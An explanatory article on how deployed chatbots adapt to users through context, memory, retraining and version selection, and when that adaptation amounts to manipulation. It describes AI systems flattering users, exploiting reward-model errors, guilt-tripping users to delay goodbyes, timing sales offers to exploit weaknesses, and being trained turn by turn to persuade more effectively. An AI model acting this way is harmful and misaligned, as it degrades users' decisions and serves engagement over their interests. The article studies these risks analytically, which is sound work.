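# Online learning and persuasion in deployed chatbots

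## What it means for a deployed chatbot to learn

A deployed chatbot is a computer program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers the public or a company's customers in ordinary language. Its behavior can change as people use it. Its replies depend on what the user wrote earlier in the conversation, and many chatbots keep notes from one conversation to the next. Companies also use people's reactions to train new versions and to decide which version to keep. Any of these changes could make a chatbot more persuasive, meaning better at changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. How much more persuasive it becomes depends on which part of the system changes and what information drives the change.

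### Weights, context and training

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. The model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model completes it more or less at random. Training makes small adjustments to the weights over millions of sentences, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations. When somebody later talks to the chatbot, the program uses the weights without changing them. It picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can bring different answers on different days even though the model has not changed.

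The context does change from moment to moment. It is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any notes from earlier conversations that the software inserts. The weights and the context together determine how likely each possible reply is. Engineers call a rule that chooses a reply given the context a policy, and a chatbot's policy is the model itself.

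A model that can only continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, a step known as fine-tuning. In the simplest version, people write good answers to sample questions, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. But good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone rarely have one correct form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning can train a model using these preferences. OpenAI described its own procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where sycophancy means flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward signal gives each response a score, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring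 responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that the calculation is the same as in ordinary training, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward, regardless of the reason for that reward.

Asking a person to score every practice answer would take far too long, so a second model, the reward model, usually stands in. People compare pairs of answers, and training fits the reward model's scores to their choices. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

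P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reply has a 50% chance of being preferred to one with an equal score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. A reward model thus predicts what raters will prefer, and its predictions contain errors. Liu and colleagues warn that a model in training may exploit those errors instead of improving. Developers commonly guard against this with a penalty. Training then raises the expected reward minus τ × D, where D measures how far the new model's replies have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

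A reward model can also steer a chatbot without further training. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N candidate replies and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applies the method to summaries, describes it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. If the reward model tends to score flattering replies higher, the replies that reach the user will tend to be more flattering, even though the chatbot's weights haven't changed.

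In an A/B test, the company gives two whole versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen groups of users over the same period and compares the results. *CARE* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind for a customer-service chatbot on a food-delivery platform in seven regions. The platform split live traffic between a new model and the incumbent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and measured satisfaction as the share of four- and five-star ratings among all valid ratings. Because both models served customers at the same time, a change to the service affected both and did not distort the comparison. For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

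### Online learning in the strict sense

*Online Learning* (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018) defines online learning as a repeated cycle in which a system receives a case, makes a prediction, finds out the right answer and updates itself before the next case arrives. "Online" here does not refer to the internet. The paper's running example is a spam filter that corrects itself after each email. In batch learning, by contrast, developers train a system on a fixed collection of data and then release it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat door with a built-in cat detector, which the maker trains once and never updates once the door is in a customer's house.

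Researchers evaluate an online learner by its regret, which is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner does almost as well as that rule on average.

A chatbot that learned in this way would face a harder problem than a spam filter does. It would see the user's reaction only to the reply it sent, not to the replies it could have sent. Problems with this kind of partial feedback are called bandit problems. An hour of conversation may also change what the user wants, whereas a spam filter's guess doesn't change whether an email is spam. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content, and so changes the data it will learn from next.

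Most public chatbots do not learn online while they talk. Their weights stay fixed between releases, and all users of a version share the same ones. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes the standard picture, in which a given input has the same probabilities of each answer for every user and on every day. The reasons are mostly practical. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the cost of training equipment, the danger that new learning wipes out old abilities, and the need for fresh safety tests after every update. Developers also lack a reliable way to roll back errors, according to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the main drawback as the loss of certification, because test scores, security reviews and outside approvals apply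 only to one exact set of weights.

Deployed chatbots may begin to update their weights during use. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a research system that does this behind an ordinary chat interface. On their test task, it forgot less than a system that relied on context alone. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to learning during use, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But Pacchiardi and colleagues still describe weight changes after release as a subject of research, and memory features as already widespread.

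Batched online learning matches periodic retraining more closely than the round-by-round cycle does. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies a learner that can revise its policy only at the end of each batch of rounds. In several of the paper's settings, worst-case regret grows in line with the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths. Over a million rounds, that quantity is √1,000,000, or 1,000, if the learner updates after every round. If it updates after every hundred rounds, there are 10,000 batches and the quantity is √(10,000 × 100²), or 10,000. The slower learner's worst-case regret can therefore be about ten times as large, but it still learns. So does a chatbot whose maker retrains it every few months on its users' reactions, if the company and the model are considered together over a long enough period.

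### Four routes of adaptation

A chatbot can therefore change with its users even though its weights hold still during every conversation. It can do so by four routes.

| Route of adaptation | What changes | What signal drives it | How fast | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | The context, as messages accumulate | What the user writes, including reactions to earlier replies | From one reply to the next | One user, until the conversation ends |
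| Stored memory | Notes or past conversations outside the model, which the software inserts into later contexts | Whatever the system saves about the user and earlier exchanges | From one conversation to the next | Usually one user; some business systems share a store |
| Retraining | The weights | Ratings, clicks, comparisons and other reward signals, often by way of a reward model | Usually weeks or months; hours in a few products | All users of the new version |
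| Choice of version | Which set of weights the company serves | Results of A/B tests: ratings, preferences, usage | With each test and release | The test group first, then all users |

The first three rows follow a classification by Pacchiardi and colleagues, who separate adaptation in context, adaptation through an external store and adaptation of the system's own parameters. They exclude new releases from a provider because a release is a one-off act, not continuous and autonomous like learning from experience. The table includes releases because leaving them out would hide too much about persuasion. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version its users rate higher is selecting among policies by their effect on people, and this selection works even if no version learns anything in use. The table also includes ordinary periodic retraining, in which staff decide when to train, for the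 same reason.

Suppose a woman named Ruth spends several weeks asking a chatbot whether to quit her job. On the first evening, it goes over her savings, her notice period and the job market. She replies that she is tired of being told to be careful. The chatbot's next reply is warmer and dwells on how unhappy she sounds. The model's weights have not changed. Its tone changed because the context now includes her complaint, and training has given the model a tendency to respond to complaints.

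Ten days later she opens a new conversation, and the chatbot's memory feature inserts a note: "Considering leaving her job. Dislikes cautious advice." The first reply is warm, though she hasn't yet said anything about tone in this conversation. Another user who typed the same opening question would get a different answer.

Ruth likes one reply, which praises her courage, and clicks the thumbs-up. The click doesn't change that conversation, but it may be added, with a great many other people's clicks, to the data for the next round of training, which may not finish until after she has resigned. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and that Temporary Chats don't use memories and aren't used for training. If praise tends to get more clicks, the retrained model will praise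 more, even when it talks to people who have never mentioned a job.

Meanwhile, the company is testing two candidate models and has randomly assigned Ruth to the group that gets the more encouraging one. That group gives higher ratings, so the company releases the encouraging model to everybody and retires the other. Ruth never learns that the other model existed or that it would have asked about her pension.

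The routes also differ in how easily anyone can undo them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts harmful documents in an external store, which an operator can delete, with harmful patterns in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. Ruth's note is a line of text that someone can erase. Once her click has gone into training, its effect isn't stored separately, so at most the company can go back to an older version for all its users.

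### Adapting to a user and refining a strategy

Adapting to a user is different from refining a strategy. A chatbot adapts when it changes its replies according to information about the user, as a doctor speaks louder to a patient with poor hearing. A fact in the context is enough for this. A chatbot refines its strategy when it changes how it replies because earlier attempts succeeded or failed, as a doctor might drop a phrase after noticing that patients who hear it stop taking their pills. This requires a record of what the system tried and some sign of how it turned out. Behdin and colleagues call such a sign an evaluative signal and accept that where it is missing altogether "there is nothing to learn from".

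Refining does not require new weights. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory systems, gave a model with frozen weights 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. The baseline version could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second version was told only whether each task had succeeded, and after each conversation it wrote itself a rule to repeat what had worked or avoid what had failed. Its success rate was 1.6 times the baseline's, or 2.6 times when it was given the correct solution after each failure. Because the baseline had no memory at all, the first result does not show how much of the gain came from knowing whether the task had succeeded and how much came from keeping notes. The second result suggests that the model learns more from richer feedback. The customers were simulated, the verdicts were always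 right, and success meant completing a bank transaction correctly. There is no equally clear test of whether a chatbot has persuaded a person. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) also found that accumulated memory frequently made systems perform worse, through false generalisations and out-of-date beliefs. If Ruth wrote her complaint on a bad evening, the note "Dislikes cautious advice" could easily be both a false generalisation and out of date.

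It matters where each route could get a sign of success. Within a conversation, the only source is Ruth's next message, and Behdin and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a limited context is enough for a chatbot to try things and work out which of them helped. With stored memory, the source depends on what the notes contain. "Ruth is thinking of quitting" allows only adaptation, whereas "Ruth came round after the story about a friend who quit" records a method and its result. When a model is retrained on ratings, each click is a signal about a particular reply. Choosing between versions gives a coarser signal, because higher ratings for the encouraging model show that it did better overall but not which of its habits was responsible.

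Even a precise signal of this kind measures Ruth's reaction, not her interests. She gives the thumbs-up on the evening of the conversation, months before anyone can know whether she was right to leave.

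## When adapting to a user becomes manipulation

Ruth's chatbot became warmer as it adapted to her, and she liked it more as a result. Whether it also manipulated her depends on how the warmth influenced her, and philosophers disagree about which features make an influence manipulative.

### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and engagement-seeking

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it more widely, for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. The wider sense suits chatbots better because fair and unfair methods are often combined. In one example from the 2024 paper, a fitness coach cites the proven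 health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body.

Persuasion in the wide sense includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, though accounts differ on which of these is essential.

A chatbot can be sycophantic without changing anyone's mind. If a user named Ruth has already decided to resign and the chatbot praises her bad plan, it has flattered her without persuading her. Engagement-seeking means trying to get people to use the product more, by any method. A chatbot can do that honestly, by being useful enough that people come back, or it can stop its advice about Ruth's pension where she most needs the rest, so that she returns for it.

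Persuasion is an effect on a person, manipulation is a way of producing that effect, sycophancy is a fault in the advice, and engagement-seeking is a purpose. One reply can involve all four. For example, the chatbot might tell Ruth that nobody else understands how brave she is, and she might then stay for another hour and drop her plan to consult her brother.

### What makes an influence manipulative

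In writing about technology, the best-known account of manipulation is that it is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it, whereas rational persuasion and coercion are done openly.

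Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) uses two examples to show how much manipulation depends on hidden influence. Friends who show off fine martinis in front of a man who shouldn't drink are only tempting him, because he can see what they are doing. But if they secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he worries about his weight, they are manipulating him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink. Recent research on chatbots still uses this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that alerts users to manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

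Plenty of manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of a guilt trip, whose target may know exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, and that people who give in to it have simply acted on a bad reason. This reply preserves their definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but only by excluding nagging and open emotional blackmail, which most people would call manipulation.

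It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Hardly any user knows why a model favours one phrase over another, and if that made influence covert, everything a chatbot wrote would be covert. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on rough but reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet guesses that health officials want him to stop, and he needn't know the psychology behind the picture. If the alcohol lobby had paid for the warning to turn smokers into drinkers, his guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. Ruth needn't understand reward models either, but she presumably assumes that the chatbot encourages her because encouragement fits her situation. If training favoured encouragement because it earns clicks, she is mistaken, and by that standard the influence is hidden.

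Other philosophers define manipulation by how it affects a person's reasoning. Robert Noggle surveys these definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). If manipulation has to bypass reasoning, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly any everyday cases qualify. If any non-rational influence counts, wearing a good suit to a job interview is manipulation. And if emotion is a proper part of reasoning, we still need a way to tell which emotional appeals are fair.

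More promising versions hold that manipulation makes reasoning worse without bypassing it. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions, and Othello reasons from them to murder. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues is of this type, and covers AI outputs likely to change what people do, believe or prefer by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The difficulty is that there are several standards for judging whether reasoning is worse. If Ruth resigns because she is miserable, she may be reasoning badly about her savings but well about her priorities.

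On a third approach, proposed by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in 1978, people manipulate by deceiving their target or playing on a supposed weakness in them. This covers guilt trips and nagging, which are hard to explain on the hidden-influence account. But good helpers also use what they know about people's weaknesses, as when a teacher plans short lessons for a pupil whose attention fades after ten minutes. Susser and colleagues distinguish influences that exploit a vulnerability from those that correct for it, such as nutrition labels, but it is hard to tell the two apart without some view of how the person ought to have chosen. Noggle has recently proposed that all manipulation induces a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or emotion, or a choice against one's better judgement. Whether nagging works this way, by weakening people's will, is still disputed.

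Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features and ask how anyone could detect each of them in a machine:

- **Incentive:** influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. For a chatbot trained on clicks, a path runs from the reply through Ruth's mood to her thumbs-up.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective. One sign would be that it changes tactics when the old ones stop working.
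- **Covertness:** the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

These four features don't define manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Intent is needed to rule out a single random reply that happens to do damage, but nobody agrees on how to measure it. Judging harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise, which is usually a guess. The features are more useful for working out what evidence is missing in a particular case than for deciding whether it was manipulation.

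### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. People accept that accidents and nature shape their choices unnoticed, but they don't expect somebody to do it deliberately. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. Together these positions imply that a chatbot can't manipulate anybody, though its maker can by building it to do so. If nobody at the company intended the hidden influence, it isn't manipulation, but it may be just as bad for users.

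Even among humans, some cases cast doubt on the view that manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend to do so.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation by function rather than intention. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping people subscribed, whatever its designers intended. On this view, an influence is manipulative when it serves some goal and the aim of showing people reasons doesn't explain why its method is used. A video recommender that picks whatever keeps people watching fits this description. So does a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, and so would a chatbot trained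 purely on approval, even when its arguments were good. Klenk concedes that the view could class generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* also argues that manipulation doesn't require intentions, partly for a practical reason. This definition lets people identify the algorithm itself as the manipulator without first finding an engineer who meant harm.

For deployed chatbots, it is more useful to say that a system can manipulate users even if nobody intended it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever raises a target such as purchases or engagement. A company does much the same when it chooses between chatbot versions by their return rate, the share of users who come back. If the chosen version makes users feel guilty, it affects them just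 as it would if an employee had written in that behaviour, and it would be odd to call it manipulation only in the second case. This view needn't excuse the company. Carroll and colleagues, who use "intent" for machines only in a behavioural sense, insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems.

### Three readings of the user's interests

People can benefit from being manipulated, as the man with the martinis might. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) therefore separates two harms. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and manipulation, as the paper defines it, always causes this harm. Outcome harm, on which the EU's AI Act mainly relies, occurs only if the influence succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests, though "interests" can mean at least three things.

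It can mean what the user wants now. This reading is the easiest to observe, because people type and click what they want, and it is the closest to most reward signals.

Whether adapting to a user is manipulation can also depend on what the user would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Allen Wood describes manipulation as disrupting the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought about it clearly and without error. Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies could ask users directly. Facebook, for instance, could ask its users how much time they would want to spend there next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed.

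Or it can mean what is good for the user, such as health, money and friendships, whether or not the user agrees.

When somebody asks when the next train leaves, what they want now, what they would want on reflection, and what is good for them are the same, but these may differ for Ruth. Tonight she wants encouragement. On reflection she would want to hear about her pension, and leaving the job may be good for her in any case.

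It is harder to judge whether a chatbot serves a user well when it changes what she wants. Suppose that in March Ruth wants a careful second opinion, but by May, after weeks of encouraging replies, she wants support for a decision she regards as made. Judged by what she wants at the time, the chatbot serves her better in May than in March, partly because it helped produce the wants it now satisfies. Asking whether she endorses the change on reflection doesn't settle whether the chatbot manipulated her, because her answer may depend on when she is asked. She might have objected in March but be grateful in May, and her gratitude may come from the same conversations.

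Using Ruth as she was in March as the standard would also be a mistake, since people change anyway and much of the change is good. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing a person with how they would have changed without the system. Someone then has to decide whether Ruth would otherwise have talked to a different chatbot, her brother or nobody. Anyone building a formal model of changing preferences has to make the same choice.

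What is good for Ruth doesn't shift with her mood, so it is the steadiest of the three. But somebody has to judge what is good for her, and the company has a stake in the answer. Outsiders can be presumptuous too. The writer Sarah Skwire complained that two economists called certain sales practices manipulative because the economists thought the customers' choices were too irrational to explain any other way. Asking users in advance what they want from the chatbot is probably the best check available, since they answer before it has had much chance to influence them, though a company that profits from their time may not like their answers.

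### A tutor, a health assistant, a sales agent and a companion

A tutor that learns which explanations work has an incentive to change its pupil's beliefs, and it does so systematically. Some researchers would class all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues disagree, giving the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't try to change students' beliefs. The tutor's pupil has asked for lessons, knows that it is trying to teach her and can check its reasons, so this isn't manipulation on any of the main accounts.

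Much depends, though, on how the tutor measures whether an explanation works. A tutor that learns from test results a month later will tend towards explanations that pupils remember, but one that learns from pupils clicking a button to say they understand may come to favour explanations that only feel clear. Pupils would then overestimate how much they know, and the tutor would have made their reasoning worse while looking just as helpful.

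A health assistant that learns which framing gets a patient to take his medicine is a harder case. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, though both statements are true. An assistant that learned which framing moved the patient would be using a bias he probably doesn't notice, so it looks manipulative whether manipulation means hidden influence or interference with reasoning.

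One defence is that the assistant has to phrase the figure somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds by comparing this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to push a rival candidate out of the door.

Tonight the patient wants to skip the pill, but on reflection he would want to finish the course, and finishing it is good for him. For Susser and colleagues, such benefits might justify the manipulation, but it would still be manipulation. His prior consent would make more difference. If he had asked the assistant at the outset to use whatever wording kept him on the course, he would know roughly what it was doing, and it would be helping him carry out his own plan. Even then, if the assistant's reward depends only on pills taken, it may get equally good at persuading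 a patient who is bored with the medicine and one who wants to stop because it makes him dizzy.

To say that a sales agent learns when a customer "gives in" suggests that the customer was resisting. He knows that the agent wants to sell him something. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, observes that people can walk away from a billboard or a used-car salesman because the profit motive is obvious. But the customer may not know why an offer arrives when it does. Suppose the agent discovers that he refuses at lunchtime but agrees late at night, after a third message. It messages him at eleven at night, and he buys a sofa that he regrets the next morning. The accounts agree that this is manipulation, because the agent is exploiting a weakness and he doesn't know the reason for the timing. If the agent had instead discovered that he buys once he knows the delivery date,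 the same kind of learning would have led it to rational persuasion.

The profit motive can also be hard to see. Lachman imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout and the cost of her divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. She thinks she is getting advice, but if the hospital has set the chatbot up to fill shifts, it is acting as a sales agent that has access to information about her debts.

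The accounts differ most over a companion chatbot that learns to delay goodbyes. Suppose it learns that users keep talking when it makes a hurt remark about being left alone, a kind of guilt appeal that researchers have recorded in real chatbots. A strict hidden-influence account would not count this as manipulation, because the remark is in plain sight and the user has merely acted on a bad reason. It clearly counts if manipulation means playing on a weakness. Susser and colleagues describe a similar tactic at Uber, whose app played on drivers' preoccupation with goals by reminding those who tried to log off that they were $10 short of making $330.

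The hidden-influence account can still cover the companion if the user is wrong about why it made the remark. He may take the remark as part of a character he enjoys, without suspecting that training retained it because it kept other people online for ten more minutes. This reading is more persuasive than the strict one, but it means that whether the companion counts as manipulative depends on what each user believes about the product.

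Suppose a user says he wants to leave, and a companion chatbot makes him feel guilty enough to stay. The engagement figures record only that he stayed. If asked on a calm afternoon, he might have chosen half an hour a night. The longer conversation may even do him good if he is lonely, but guilt would still be an unfair way to get it. A chatbot that reminds him before he goes that he meant to ring his sister also delays the goodbye, but it does so by giving him a reason rather than making him feel guilty.

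## How a chatbot adjusts its approach within one conversation

A chatbot's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but it can still change its approach because each reply depends on everything written so far. For example, if a joke falls flat with a user who is about to say goodnight, a companion chatbot can try something else, even if the conversation is its only source of information.

### Rereading the conversation

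At every turn, the model rereads the whole conversation, with the user's newest message added at the end. If the user wrote "please stop quoting statistics" an hour earlier, those words are still in the context and make another statistic less likely. This sensitivity to earlier messages can make a model more sycophantic as a conversation grows.

A model with fixed weights can adapt like this because of what it learned from. Its training text came from a great many kinds of writer, and the next word is easier to predict once it is clear which kind is writing. The review *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) expresses the idea in a formula. If z stands for the hidden kind of text, then for a model that predicts as well as possible:

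P(next word | text so far) = sum over all z of P(next word | z) × P(z | text so far)

The last term estimates what kind of text this is (z) from the text alone, and each new message changes the estimate. Training rewards good predictions, so it also favours good estimates of z, even though they are not an explicit training target. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* adds that an ideal predictor of this sort adapts faster, on average, than any other to tasks like those it trained on. In a chat, z includes what sort of person the user is. Short, irritable messages suggest a different person from long, anxious ones, so they make different replies likely.

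### A worked example

Suppose a clinic's chatbot is trying to persuade a patient named Daniel to get a flu vaccination. Half the clinic's patients are persuaded by evidence and half by reassurance, and the chatbot can't tell at first which type Daniel is. Patients of the evidence type ask for a source with probability 0.6 in each message, compared with 0.2 for the reassurance type.

Daniel asks where a figure comes from. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the chance that he is the evidence type:

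(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

In his next message he asks for another source. The calculation now starts from 0.75:

(0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

Suppose the approach matching a patient's type succeeds 40% of the time and the other approach 10%. Before Daniel wrote anything, each approach had a 25% chance of success (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%). After his two requests, citing evidence had a 37% chance (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%).

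Daniel's type happens to be easy to identify. Other patients' messages can point both ways. If the chatbot picks the approach that seems better after two messages from each patient, its average success rate rises from 25% to about 32%. Identifying every patient's type with certainty would raise it to 40%.

The chatbot can also learn from its own failures, but slowly. Suppose it cites a clinical trial and Daniel is unmoved. Evidence fails with 60% of the patients it suits and 90% of the rest, so one failure lowers the probability that it suits Daniel only from 0.90 to about 0.86. Reassurance would become more likely to work only after six failures in a row, and few patients would keep talking that long. A single conversation therefore gives a chatbot much more opportunity to adapt to a user than to refine a strategy by trial and error.

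The calculation counts Daniel's two requests as separate pieces of evidence. If he repeated himself only because the chatbot ignored the first request, the second adds much less information about him.

All of this is a model of the chatbot's behaviour, not of the calculations inside the network, which need not contain a number such as 0.90 or a category for patients who like evidence.

### How closely real models follow the example

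Ordinary language models are often worse at this than the example suggests. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller, who then revealed which flight he had wanted. His preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stayed the same across all five rounds. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51%, and several smaller models hardly rose above the one-in-three rate of guessing. Human volunteers improved from 39% to 47%. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often use rules of thumb, such as assuming that everybody wants the cheapest option.

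These models are much older than the ones now in public use, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. The more lasting result is that the models apparently learned more about updating from seeing how a good guesser changes its guesses than from seeing the right answer every time. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the models scored between 68% and 76% after five rounds. Copies trained on the correct answers scored only 53% to 62%.

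*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looks for anything resembling a belief about the traveller inside these models. In the version trained on the Bayesian program's guesses, such a belief could be read from the middle layers of the network, and altering it had a partial effect on the recommendations. The paper reports no such signal in the original model. A model can therefore have an internal estimate of the user, but adaptive replies alone don't prove that it has one.

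Real models also break a basic rule of Bayesian updating, that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The models convicted more often when the prosecution's strongest evidence came first, even when told to update like a Bayesian.

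A chatbot may not need to work out what its listener is like to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, in a game where a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policies. The persuader has to decide which facts to reveal and which to hold back based on what the listener knows and values. When the listener was a strictly rational program and o3 had to find these things out by asking, it won 6% of games, no better than chance, while human persuaders won 29%. When o3 could see the listener's knowledge and values from the start, it won 65% and the humans won 22%.

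The researchers then replaced the program with people who held their own opinions. When the persuaders had no information about these listeners, o3 won 43% of games and humans won 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. o3 asked about the listener's views only 0.6 times per game and mostly supplied facts, about five per game, twice as many as the humans did. It played only 23 such games, and the researchers excluded more than half of all the games they ran, mainly because the listeners' first choices didn't fit their stated values. Even so, the experiment suggests that a chatbot that changes someone's mind hasn't necessarily adapted to that person. It may have said a great deal, some of which happened to work.

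### Training a chatbot to adjust

An ordinary chatbot adjusts to its listener largely as a by-product of learning to predict text and please raters. Developers can also train for this deliberately, but they need to know which remarks helped. If training rewards only the final agreement in a long conversation, it credits every message equally, including the useless ones.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE-RPO, a method that rewards a persuader model after each turn. The persuader is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and the listener is a larger one, Qwen3-14B, which plays a character with a hidden profile. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer must persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol that he helped to invent. The doctor will dispute the statistics, and he secretly fears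 that a change would reopen the review of two cases that went wrong. Other characters resist because they feel their identity is under threat, dislike pressure, or are undecided. The persuader isn't shown the profile and has to discover the reasons for resistance through the conversation.

After each of the listener's replies, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener model:

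- Has the persuader understood what worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than I was before?

For each question, the software takes the probability that the model would answer "yes" and subtracts the probability of "no". It then averages the three results, which gives a number B between −1 and +1, and deletes the copy. The reward for turn t is half the change in that number:

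reward = (B after turn t − B after turn t−1) / 2

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager wants the head of the lab to repeat an experiment before publishing it. The persuader's first two messages leave B at about −0.98. It then proposes a 30-day plan without forms or committees. B rises to 0.45, and the message would earn a reward of (0.45 + 0.98) / 2, or about 0.72. Training also includes a reward at the end of 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for a refusal. Another model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy.

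The researchers tested the trained persuader on 120 new scenarios, with the same listener model:

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructions only | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only at the end | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
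| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only turn by turn | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-4B with PROBE-RPO (both rewards) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

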